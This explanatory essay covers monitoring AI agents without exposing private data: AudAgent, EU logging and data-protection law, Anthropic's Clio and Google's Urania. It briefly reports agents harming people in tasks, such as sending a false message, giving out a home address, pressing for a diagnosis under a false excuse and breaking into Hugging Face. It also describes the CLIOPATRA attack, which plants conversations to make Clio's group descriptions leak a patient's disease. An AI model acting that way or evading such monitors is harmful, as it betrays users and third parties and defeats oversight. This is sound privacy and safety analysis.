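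Voting helps most when the models make different mistakes. If three models each read a clause correctly nine times in ten, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. The gain is smaller if the models misread the same vague clause, as models trained on similar text may well do. AudAgent needs to run the vote only once for each policy, and the models receive the public policy, not the user's data.

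When the agent starts work, AudAgent examines the data the agent exchanges with the user and with outside tools. It looks for sensitive items with Presidio, an open-source program from Microsoft that recognises data such as phone numbers and payment card numbers in text. Presidio runs on the user's device, so this step sends nothing to another company. AudAgent then uses the policy's five terms to describe what the agent has done with each item.

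Now it can compare the two. Zheng and colleagues define compliance as a logical relation, which in simplified form is:

P ⊨ (data, collection, purpose, recipient, retention)

P is the policy, the brackets hold what AudAgent observed, and the symbol between them means the policy permits the whole combination. Suppose the policy permits an agent to use a phone number to confirm a booking. If the agent sends the number to an advertiser, it fails the test because the policy doesn't permit that recipient.

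The policy and the agent often use different terms. For example, a policy may mention "contact details" where the agent handles a phone number, so AudAgent uses a graph that records which terms fall under which. It also converts the policy into state machines, simple programs that move from one state to another as events occur, so that it can check each action as it happens without going back over the whole session.

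AudAgent shows the user the agent's actions in a browser window and highlights possible violations. It can also block an action. Users can add their own rules, such as a list of forbidden words or a ban on a whole category of data, and these can be stricter than the provider's policy.

### What the tests found

Zheng and colleagues tested AudAgent on agents built with common developers' toolkits, and their case studies use AutoGen, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft. Many of the privacy policies they examined had no explicit safeguard for highly sensitive data such as US Social Security numbers. Many agents, including some powered by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, did not refuse to pass such data to third-party tools, but AudAgent blocked these operations. The study dates from 2025, so current models may refuse more often.

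If a provider's policy is permissive about Social Security numbers or doesn't mention them, an agent can disclose them without breaking any explicit promise. AudAgent prevented this only by overriding the policy with a stricter rule. Its comparison with the published policy shows whether the company follows that policy, but users who want protection from a weak policy need rules from another source.

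Robb would have needed such a rule. A ban on sending his home address without his approval could have stopped Muse from giving it to Usman. It would not have stopped the message "Yep I'm here!", which contained no sensitive data but was harmful because it was false. Muse would also have had to interrupt Robb for approval at every pickup, although he had tried Muse to avoid the bargaining.

Ana's rule is harder to apply. Software can recognise a Social Security number by its format, but an agent can reveal a diagnosis by naming a clinic or a drug. In a message to the insurer, AudAgent might catch the name of the illness but miss a clinic or drug name that implies it.

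A more basic obstacle to using AudAgent with Muse is that Zheng and colleagues assume the software directing the agent runs on the user's device, even if the language model runs elsewhere. Meta runs each Muse agent on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) in Meta's cloud. A user could not install a monitor there without Meta's help, and a monitor on the user's phone could check only the data that passed through it.

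Zheng and colleagues also assume that the model's provider and the outside tools are semi-honest. AudAgent can monitor what an agent sends them, but no program on Ana's device can confirm that a company deletes her chats after 30 days.

### The people the user's monitor leaves out

AudAgent has a major advantage over a monitor run by the provider because its check reveals the message from Ana's sister to nobody new. AudAgent may display the message, but only to Ana, who could already read it. The provider of the language model still receives whatever the agent sends to the model.

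The arrangement protects Ana's sister much less than it protects Ana. Zheng and colleagues count a user's personal files as data from the user, and none of the five parts of an entry records whom the information is about or whether that person agreed. An agent could upload years of the sister's messages while AudAgent reported full compliance. Ana could write a rule to prevent this, but her sister would have to rely on her to do so.

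A counterparty is in a similar position. Even a perfect monitor on Robb's computer would have shown its warnings to Robb, so Usman would still not have known that he was dealing with an agent or that nobody was coming down to meet him.

The approach is weakest when the user is the one causing harm. Someone who uses an agent to harass a former partner or defraud buyers on Marketplace can write lenient rules, ignore the warnings or switch the monitor off. They can also edit or delete the record, so a regulator could not treat a user's log as independent evidence. This is not a defect in the work, since Zheng and colleagues set out to protect users. They suggest that companies could use AudAgent to check their own agents against their privacy policies. That might uncover misconduct by a company's agent, but a fraudulent user may not break any privacy policy.

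Regulators expect protection for people other than the user. When Meta launched Muse in Britain, Paul Arnold, chief executive of the ICO, said that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how it uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary reporting scheme that would let the ICO scrutinise the product, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*.

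A regulator could gather some evidence of its own without reading anyone's correspondence. It could fill test accounts with invented messages, much as Reuters and Signal staged their tests, and use a tool like AudAgent to see where an agent sends them. This would show how the agent tends to behave, but not whether it gave out a particular person's address on a particular night.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has already got X, Elon Musk's social network, to stop training AI on data that Grok Bot had gathered about people who were not its users, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal*. One example of such data was a holiday photo sent to a friend who had connected the agent. A monitor on the sender's phone would have shown only that the photo had reached the friend.

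## European law: a duty to keep logs and a duty to keep little

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, will require companies to keep logs of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Both laws could apply to the log of the insurer's agent, which asked Ana's agent what her appointment was for.

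### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. It defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. If the insurer licenses its agent from a software company, the software company is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. An insurer that builds its own agent is both the provider and the deployer.

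| Article | Who bears the duty | What it requires for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Build the system so that people can interpret its output, override it and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them |

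Article 12 leaves the content of the log fairly open. The log must record events that help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor how it operates. Only remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, has a fixed minimum: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article does not require an insurer to store every word its agent exchanges.

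Articles 19 and 26 both require a retention period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law. Banks and insurers keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

Human oversight is another reason to read the logs, because an employee who is supposed to overrule a wrongful refusal needs to see what Ana's agent requested and why the insurer's agent refused. Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and to report serious incidents immediately.

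These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some insurance decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

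One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By the October 2026 update, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Companies therefore have little official guidance on how detailed their logs should be.

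### Which agents fall outside

Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, but only the specific uses it lists in each area count as high-risk. These duties would not have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because testing software for exploitable flaws is not a listed use.

The high-risk list covers health insurance only for risk assessment and pricing. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) excludes claims management, meaning software that checks whether a claim is valid under the policy or calculates how much to pay, although the Commission accepts that the result may affect the benefit a customer gets from her insurance. The draft, dated 19 May 2026, is not binding.

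Ana wants approval before her visit, not payment after it, but the insurer's agent does much the same check if it only looks up whether her policy covers a specialist. By the draft's reasoning, that agent is probably not high-risk. It would be high-risk if it evaluated Ana's risk profile to decide whether to cover her, or used the request to add an exclusion to her policy. Whether or not the agent is high-risk, a wrongful refusal could keep her from seeing the specialist.

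Software that evaluates people's eligibility for essential healthcare on behalf of a public authority is high-risk. A public insurer might therefore have to log a decision that a private insurer could make without any logging duty under the Act.

An insurer's software does not leave the high-risk class just because an employee approves each decision. It may fall outside the class if it does only a narrow procedural task, such as summarising medical reports that a case handler must then review, and does not profile people. The Commission would also assess linked agents together. If the approval agent passed Ana's request to a second agent that set premiums, and the insurer intended them to work together for that purpose, both would belong to one high-risk system.

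Ana's own agent and the clinic's booking agent do not appear to be on the list either. But the European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A line in the terms of service would not be enough to exclude them. This makes the high-risk rules harder to evade, but it could also oblige the provider of a personal assistant to keep logs of its customers' affairs for six months. Ana would have no such duty, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities.

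Some older systems may also be exempt. Under the Act as first passed, the duties apply to systems already in use before 2 August 2026 only if their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### What the GDPR requires of the same log

The GDPR already applies to high-risk and ordinary systems alike. It covers any information about an identifiable living person, which includes nearly everything Ana's agent sends the insurer.

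The insurer first needs a lawful basis for keeping the data. The GDPR recognises six, including consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, and a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. Once the AI Act's duties start, an insurer with a high-risk agent will be able to rely on them as a legal obligation. An insurer whose agent only checks claims will need another basis, perhaps its legitimate interest in being able to review and defend its decisions. Without the AI Act's duties to rely on, it will find a long, detailed log harder to justify. Health data needs a further justification from a narrower list, such as explicit consent or the need to defend a legal claim.

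Purpose limitation means that a company must collect data for a stated purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one. If the insurer keeps a log to check its agent for errors, its pricing department should not be able to search that log for reasons to raise Ana's premium. Data minimisation limits the data to what the purpose requires. Storage limitation means that the insurer may keep the data in a form that identifies Ana for no longer than the purpose requires, though the GDPR does not set a fixed period.

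The people Ana writes to have rights as well. Suppose her agent answers the insurer's question by forwarding an email chain in which her sister describes their mother's failing memory. The insurer now holds health data about the mother, who is not its customer and has agreed to nothing. A company that obtains someone's personal data from another source must normally tell that person within a month, unless an exception applies, such as when this would take disproportionate effort. Writing to the mother would also reveal what her daughters had said about her. The insurer could protect her by deleting the email, but that would destroy the best evidence that Ana's agent had leaked it.

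The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activity, so Ana is not responsible under it when her agent reads her sister's email. The exemption does not cover the companies that provide the means of processing that email.

### The insurer's record of Ana's request

A record that served both laws might contain:

- the time of the request and the version of the agent that handled it
- a reference number that leads to Ana's policy through a separate database
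- the policy term that the agent applied, and its decision
- the kind of further information it asked for, if any
- the employee who reviewed or overruled the decision.

With this record, a reviewer could see that the agent asked about the purpose of the visit and count how often it asked other customers. If the insurer needs medical details, it can get them from Ana's doctor and store them in her claims file. The log then needs only a note that the details arrived.

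The insurer has to justify each item it keeps in the log, because the GDPR does not list forbidden entries. If the policy covers any specialist visit, the insurer would struggle to justify keeping the diagnosis, the mother's illness, or any passage of the agent's reasoning that repeats either fact. Replacing Ana's name with a number reduces the harm if the log is stolen, but the record remains personal data as long as somebody can link the number back to her.

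If Ana complains that the insurer's agent used a false excuse to press her agent for the diagnosis, as the outside agents did in the tests by Gomaa and colleagues, the short record will show that the insurer's agent asked for the diagnosis but not how it asked. The insurer could keep the full text for a few weeks while complaints come in, and the short record for longer.

How long the insurer may keep the short record depends on whether the agent is classed as high-risk. If it is, the insurer will normally have to keep the record for at least six months, which would cover a dispute in March about an approval in January. If it isn't, the AI Act sets no minimum, and the insurer must choose a period it can defend, such as the time customers have to challenge a decision. Other insurance or accounting rules may require the insurer to keep the decision itself for years, but they don't automatically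 justify keeping the conversation that led to it.

### Who is responsible, and what regulators advise

The insurer is the controller for its agent's handling of Ana's request, since it decides why and how to use her data. A software company that hosts the agent and follows the insurer's instructions is a processor. If that company also used the conversations to train its own models, it would normally become a controller for that use. The clinic is the controller of its own booking records. The role of the company behind Ana's agent is less clear, because Ana chooses the task while the company decides much of what happens to the data.

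In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance titled *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. It covers agents that use other companies' services and agents that are themselves a service from another company. In both cases, controller and processor roles need specific analysis, according to Iglesias in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*. The controller must also document where the data goes.

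This matters for deletion as well as blame. Ana's provider, the insurer and the insurer's software company may each have a copy of the same exchange and a separate reason to keep it. If the insurer deletes its copy after six months, the other two copies may remain.

The AEPD's practical advice is mostly about storing less data and keeping it separate. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, the AEPD's recommendations include filtering, pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), separate compartments in an agent's memory and strict retention periods. Separate compartments could stop the agent that files Ana's expense claim from finding the referral it opened for her appointment. The AEPD also thinks that a well-designed agent can strengthen compliance with data protection law, according to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection*. For example, an agent could apply a deletion rule more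 consistently than people would.

### When a court wants the logs

A court order can prevent a company from deleting data on schedule. Newspapers and authors are suing OpenAI in the United States for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The duty to keep preserving new chats ended in late September. While that duty lasted, OpenAI had to preserve chats that users expected it to delete within its usual 30 days.

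The newspapers then asked for a sample of conversations to see how people use ChatGPT to produce text that the newspapers say infringes their copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI objected that this would harm its users' privacy. In early December Wang refused to reconsider, and on 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders.

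According to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), OpenAI had itself proposed a sample of 20 million conversations, but it wanted to search the sample and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. This would have exposed far fewer users, but it would also have left the plaintiffs with a selection made by their opponent. The court also thought the other conversations could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, an exception in American copyright law.

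Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes the three safeguards Wang relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, their de-identification, and a protective order restricting how the parties may use the material. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that Stein found Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance.

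The reduction protects individual conversations better than it protects heavy users. If the full collection held 20 billion conversations and the sample was random, each conversation had a one in 1,000 chance of being selected, but a person with 1,000 conversations had about a 63% chance of having at least one selected.

De-identification is also difficult in free text. A conversation with Ana's name removed might still contain her clinic, the date of her appointment and her sister's account of their mother's illness. Some reports call the logs "anonymized" and others "de-identified". The difference matters in Europe because the GDPR covers data that someone can still link to a person, but not truly anonymous data.

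The case involved chats rather than agents' logs, and American rules on evidence applied. But a European insurer may also have to produce records in a lawsuit, and promising to use a log only to check the agent would not necessarily prevent that. The surest way to protect a patient's diagnosis is not to record it. However, the newspapers could test OpenAI's account of how people use ChatGPT only because the conversations still existed, and a patient suing an insurer over wrongful refusals would also need records.

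### Do the two duties conflict?

There is a good argument that a company can comply with both laws by designing its logs carefully. Article 12 specifies what a log is for but mostly leaves its content open, so a company can record events without copying conversations. The six-month minimum for keeping logs has an exception for data protection law, and the GDPR allows a company to keep data that another law requires it to keep.

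Those last two provisions are of limited help because each refers to the other. An insurer can cite the AI Act's exception for data protection law to delete logs early, or the GDPR's allowance for legal obligations to keep everything. It is also unclear whether the general principle of storage limitation is enough to shorten the six-month minimum, or whether the exception needs a more specific rule. The Commission can advise, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

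The argument that the two duties really conflict depends on how much a useful log has to contain. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI systems work together, ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, times and tool calls are not enough to comply. It says logs should also capture confusion over who delegated what and ineffective oversight, which cause many serious failures. This means more recording, but not necessarily more private text. For example, an entry showing that an employee approved 200 refusals in ten minutes would reveal poor oversight without mentioning anyone's illness. Formats for recording delegation can also leave out the content of the task.

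Careful design looks sufficient for the insurer's agent in most cases, because the agent does one job under known rules and the insurer can work out in advance which facts a reviewer will need. Those facts are much harder to predict for a general-purpose agent. OpenAI could reconstruct the Medicare breach because it had kept detailed records before anyone knew they would matter. Equally detailed records of an agent working in Ana's mailbox would include her letters, and a company could not easily show under the GDPR that it needed to keep them all in case one later proved useful.

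## Clio: studying traffic through summaries

The provider of a general-purpose assistant may want to find unanticipated kinds of misuse without having its staff read customers' conversations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one approach in December 2024. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which AI models read the conversations and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them.

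### From conversations to groups

Suppose Ana's agent runs on Claude and Clio samples the conversation in which she asked for an appointment. Clio would process it in four steps.

1. It extracts "facets", or features, of the conversation. Software counts some of them, such as the number of turns. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, supplies others, such as the user's overall request in at most two sentences. Ana's might read: "The user asked for help booking a specialist and getting an insurer's approval."
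2. Another model turns each request into a list of 768 numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups the requests whose numbers lie close together.
3. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 summaries from each group and the 50 most similar ones from outside it. It writes a short name and a two-sentence description that set the group apart.
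4. Claude sorts the groups into broader categories, and those into broader ones still. A thousand small groups might end up under ten headings.

Analysts can then browse the groups on a map or a tree and see, for example, which are most common in Japanese conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. The first step accounts for $45 of that because it is the only step where a model reads every conversation.

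### Four layers of privacy

Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a person, a small group of people or a particular organisation, such as a business with 15 employees. Clio has four layers of protection to keep such information from analysts.

First, the model that summarises Ana's request has instructions to leave out names, places, contact details and any other proper nouns. Clio then discards every group with too few conversations or accounts, so one busy user can't form a group alone. The model that describes the remaining groups also has instructions to leave out private information. Finally, another model, the auditor, grades each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes any graded 1 or 2.

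The models still read Ana's whole conversation, inside a secure environment that most staff cannot enter. A small number of authorised employees can open the individual records behind a group. Ana therefore has to trust Anthropic's access rules as well as the four layers.

### Anthropic's own tests

To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on subjects from 20 known categories. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. It correctly assigned 84% of a similar set about harmful subjects. Invented conversations are probably tidier than real ones, so the team also checked 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main failure was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out requests.

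To test privacy, the researchers ran the auditor at three points in the process. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the individual summaries. It gave nearly all the group descriptions a 5 and none a 3 or lower.

This is less conclusive than it sounds. The paper gives the sample as 5,000 conversations in one place and 25,000 in another. If the groups held about 100 conversations each, as the cost estimate assumes, the auditor checked only 50 or 250 descriptions. Finding no leaks is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6% for 50 descriptions, or about 1% for 250. The result also depends on the auditor's accuracy. It scored 98% on a test of 1,237 descriptions, about half of which contained fictional private details inserted by the team, but the test did not include deliberate attempts to fool it.

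### When Anthropic can trace a result to an account

These privacy results apply to Clio's use in research. Anthropic also uses Clio to find people who break its rules, and when it does, it switches off two of the four layers.

| | Research run | Safety run |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum group sizes | Yes | No |
| Auditor removes private descriptions | Yes | No |
| Whose conversations | Free and Pro users | Free and Pro users, and some business traffic |
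| Who sees the results | Analysts, and the public if Anthropic publishes them | A small number of authorised staff |
| Link to an account | Not in the results, though a few staff can open the records behind them | Yes |

The difference is justified because Anthropic can't ban an account it can't identify. In one safety run, Clio found a large group of conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues say Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone, so designated staff read the conversations first.

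How much privacy Ana gets therefore depends on why Anthropic is running Clio. In a research run, her request would be hidden among many others, but in a safety run a group of three people could still appear, and staff could trace it to her.

### From chats to agents

Anthropic used Clio on agents almost from the start. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. It ran Clio on a large sample of computer-use conversations to find risks that its pre-release tests had missed, and used the results to refine its safeguards and act against some accounts.

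Researchers have also used Clio and similar systems to study general chatbot use, education, the economy and health. Anthropic now calls Clio "Anthropic Insights", and in August 2026 the company presented a pilot in which outside researchers study Claude usage data.

Agents' work is harder to summarise than chats. The accuracy tests used chats, and the summaries did worst on long conversations with several requests, which are typical of agents. Agents' records can also be enormous, like the transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in. At Claude 3 Haiku's 2024 price, reading a million tokens would cost 25 cents, about 500 times what Clio spent on an average chat. The published results from 2024 also left out business customers, including companies that build their own agents on Claude.

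### An attack on the layers

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested in *CLIOPATRA* whether an attacker could expose another user by planting conversations in the sample. They built their own copy of Clio and ran it on 1,000 real chats from a public dataset, plus chats from invented patients. The attacker knew each patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the patient's disease.

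When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for educated guesses from the known facts. In a more cautious version of the attack, the attacker answered only when a group description revealed the disease. This attacker answered for 17% of patients and was right every time. When the copy ran on other companies' models, the cautious attacker answered for up to 65% of patients.

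Larger samples protected most people. Among 100,000 chats, the cautious attack on the Claude version worked for only 2% of patients, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. The answers for those 2% were still always right. Clio often runs on more than 100,000 chats, so an ordinary user's risk from this attack is probably small.

Across four families of models, the attack exposed the disease in 163 group descriptions, and the auditor flagged none of them. It gave more than half the top grade, on the grounds that they contained no names or places and that the symptoms were common. The auditor checked for information that identifies someone. A stranger can't identify anyone from a description of a 34-year-old woman with a certain illness, but a colleague who knows Ana's age and one of her symptoms may recognise her and learn the rest.

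Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. An outside audit during the August pilot failed to re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider that researchers, or people they know, might plant conversations before a study. Kairouz works at Google and helped design Urania, the company's alternative to Clio, so he has some interest in the result.

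Fixed categories would leave less room for such leaks. OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT sorts chats under labels chosen in advance and publishes only results that combine 100 users. An attacker can't make a label reveal a disease that isn't on the list, although rare combinations of labels could still identify someone. But a fixed list won't reveal a kind of misuse that nobody has listed.

### How two counts can expose one person

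Minimum group sizes can fail even when nobody plants anything. Suppose a provider publishes a running count each evening of the people who have used an agent to ask Ana's clinic about a particular illness, and withholds any count below 50. The count is 60 on Monday and 61 on Tuesday, so both are published. But anyone who knows that Ana was the only person to contact the clinic on Tuesday can tell that she asked about the illness.

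Differential privacy limits what such a comparison can reveal. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the usual definition. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Adding or removing Ana's record can thus multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means more privacy. Publishing the clinic's exact count exceeds this limit because a result of 61 is certain with Ana's record and impossible without it.

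The provider can pass the test by adding random noise to each count. Urania uses the discrete Laplace mechanism, in which zero is the most likely noise value and each step away from zero divides the probability by e^ε. With ε = 0.5, the chance of adding zero is about 24% and the chance of adding exactly one is about 15%.

Suppose the provider publishes a count of 61 on Tuesday. If Ana asked about the illness, the true count is 61 and the noise was zero, which had a 24% chance. If she didn't, the true count is 60 and the noise was one, which had a 15% chance. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should then believe there is about a 62% chance that she asked. No other published number would justify a higher probability. The noise is usually no more than a few people either way, so the clinic still learns that roughly 60 people have asked.

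Repeated reports weaken the protection. Ana's record also affects the count on every later evening, and the values of ε add up. After 30 evenings the total is 15, which allows a factor of about 3.3 million and leaves almost no protection. To keep the total at 0.5, the provider would need to add noise of around 85 to each count, which is more than the count itself. Noise reduces accuracy much less when groups are large and reports are rare.

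### Urania and its cost in quality

Urania applies differential privacy to a process much like Clio's. It adds noise when it groups the conversations and again when it counts them, and drops groups that look too small. It then takes a sample of conversations from each remaining group, and a model assigns each one up to five keywords from a list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and gives only the most common keywords to the model that writes the group's description. That model never receives a conversation, so the privacy guarantee holds even if another model has failed to remove a name.

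Liu and colleagues compared Urania's results with those of a simplified Clio on the same public chats. Without noise, Urania captured 91% of the simplified Clio's topics. It captured 72% at the weakest privacy setting and only 8% at the strongest, as the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting had a total ε of about 5, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 148. Privacy as strict as in the clinic example would presumably reduce coverage further.

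The descriptions also became vaguer. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the question under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An AI judge still preferred Urania's descriptions 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because the judge gave both systems less than 1.4 out of 5 when scoring them separately.

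Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation, not a person. If Ana's agent has 20 conversations in the sample, an ε of 5 for each becomes 100 for all 20. This matters more for agents than for chats because an agent may start many conversations from one instruction.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on a version of Urania. With Claude models and ε = 25, the attacker's confident answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio. Noise therefore seems to help in practice even at ε = 25, where the formal privacy guarantee is very weak. At ε = 50, however, the attacker was always right when the system ran on Qwen, a family of open-weight models.

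*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that Google has since used Urania on real requests to create and edit images. The paper claims that the summaries will not contain sensitive data even if the keywords do, which is slightly more than differential privacy guarantees. Differential privacy hides what any one conversation contributes, but a project's confidential name could still appear if hundreds of employees had typed it and it had reached the keyword list.

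Another limit is that earlier work mostly counts one attribute at a time, according to *SHIP* (2026), which compares several differentially private methods. A monitor might learn how many agents contacted clinics and how many made payments, but not how many did both.

### Automated checks that keep no log

Unlike Clio, live checks don't need stored conversations, but running a large model on every message takes a lot of compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, describes a way to use less, in which a simple check examines everything and a more compute-intensive one examines only what the first finds suspicious. Engineers have used this idea since at least 2001, when Viola and Jones applied it to recognising objects in images.

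The first check can be an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computed while processing the text, so it needs very little extra compute. If the probe flags the text, a separate language model reads the exchange and decides. According to the Google paper, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues showed in 2025 that this combination performs almost as well as the language model alone and uses not much more compute than the probe.

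As a hypothetical example, if the second check uses 100 times as much compute as the first and examines 2% of messages, the two checks together average 3 units of compute per message, instead of the 100 needed to run the second check on every message. The weakness is that the second check can't catch anything the first one misses.

False alarms are also a privacy problem. Suppose 100 messages in a million are harmful. The first check catches 95 of them but also flags 20,000 harmless ones. The second check confirms 90 of the 95 and clears 99% of the harmless ones, leaving 200 false alarms. More than two-thirds of the remaining alerts are false, and the provider must either have somebody read the flagged messages or act on them unread.

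Clio has helped Anthropic find errors of this kind. Tamkin and colleagues compared the company's safety classifiers with another model's ratings of 500,000 conversations. The classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and requests for help with a CV, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Anthropic could find these patterns only because it had kept the conversations.

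### Zero retention and its exceptions

Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider does not store their traffic. Anthropic offers this, subject to its approval, to some customers who use Claude through its programming interface or who use its coding agent, Claude Code, on an enterprise plan. It does not store their inputs or outputs except when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. The legal exception could matter a lot if a court demands records, as one did in the newspapers' case against OpenAI.

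Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, a policy from 2024 or earlier, set a seven-year retention period for these scores, though the current period may differ. A score contains far less information than a conversation, but a record that Ana's account triggered a classifier for a particular subject could still reveal something about her.

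Anthropic's *API and data retention* also excludes Console and Workbench, the company's web tools for developers, from the agreement. In March 2026 Anthropic excluded the feature that lets Claude execute code, which many agents would need. Consumer accounts, such as one Ana might open herself, do not qualify.

The largest exception took effect on 9 June 2026. Anthropic now keeps data for 30 days when customers use Fable or Mythos, two of its advanced models, even if they have a zero-retention agreement. Other models remain under the old terms, so a law firm or hospital that wants zero retention must use a different model. Anthropic seems to have decided that live checks are not enough for Fable and Mythos, presumably because some misuse can be recognised only later or across several conversations.

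Anthropic leaves some organisations with zero-retention agreements out of both the research and safety runs of Clio, so their agents could take part in a harmful pattern without appearing in any group.

### What the groups reveal about Ana's agent

Clio works best on questions about many conversations. It could show that requests for insurance approval are rising, or that many accounts are reserving and cancelling appointments in the same way. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for finding a single serious event and cannot establish what a user intended or prove that something did not happen. Whether Ana's agent told the insurer about her diagnosis is a question about a single event, and the first privacy layer is supposed to remove the detail that would answer it.

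An analyst could get somewhat closer with a better question, because a facet can be any question that a model can answer about a conversation. One facet might be whether the agent disclosed something the user had told it to withhold. If the answer was yes in 3% of conversations about insurance, Anthropic would have learned something important about its model without any employee reading a diagnosis, although some of that 3% would be mistakes by the model answering the question.

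Ana would not know whether she was in the 3%. To find out, somebody would have to go back to her conversation and compare what the agent sent with what she had allowed it to send, which requires a record of both.

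## Audit records that follow a delegated task

To check whether Ana's agent kept to her instructions, a monitor needs records of what she allowed and what the agent did, and a way to match the two. In 2024 Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, all of which would help.

The simplest agent identifier shows the clinic that software made the request. A more specific one identifies Ana's agent, and an attached "agent card" might list the agent's user, developer and provider, its goal, and the tools it can use. A clinic that received thousands of false bookings could use the cards to find out who was responsible. But a full card on every request would also reveal a lot about Ana to every recipient, so Chan and colleagues suggest including more information for riskier activities.

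### Who may open the records

Chan and colleagues would limit access to records by granularity and quantity. Granularity is the amount of detail a reader gets. Aggregated records might show how many requests the insurer's agent refused last month, de-identified records would show each refusal without a name, and identifiable records would show that one of them was Ana's. Quantity is the number of records a reader can reach. A reader might have access to all of them, only those that match an approved query, or only particular records that the reader requests with a compelling reason.

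A monitor could give a researcher every record without names, and give an investigator one record with Ana's name on it. Chan and colleagues argue that each reader should get the minimum needed for a legitimate purpose, and that investigating a specific person might require approval from an independent adjudicator. They accept that some regulators need more information. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, for example, collects the identities of large traders so that it can add up each trader's holdings across brokers.

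Chan and colleagues warn that governments and providers, including cloud companies, could abuse such information. So few cloud companies dominate the market that monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. If banks and other services accepted only agents from certified providers, Ana might have to choose among companies that all log far more than they need. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring identifiers only for high-risk tools and letting users or their representatives decide how others may use the records.

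### A shared thread through separate records

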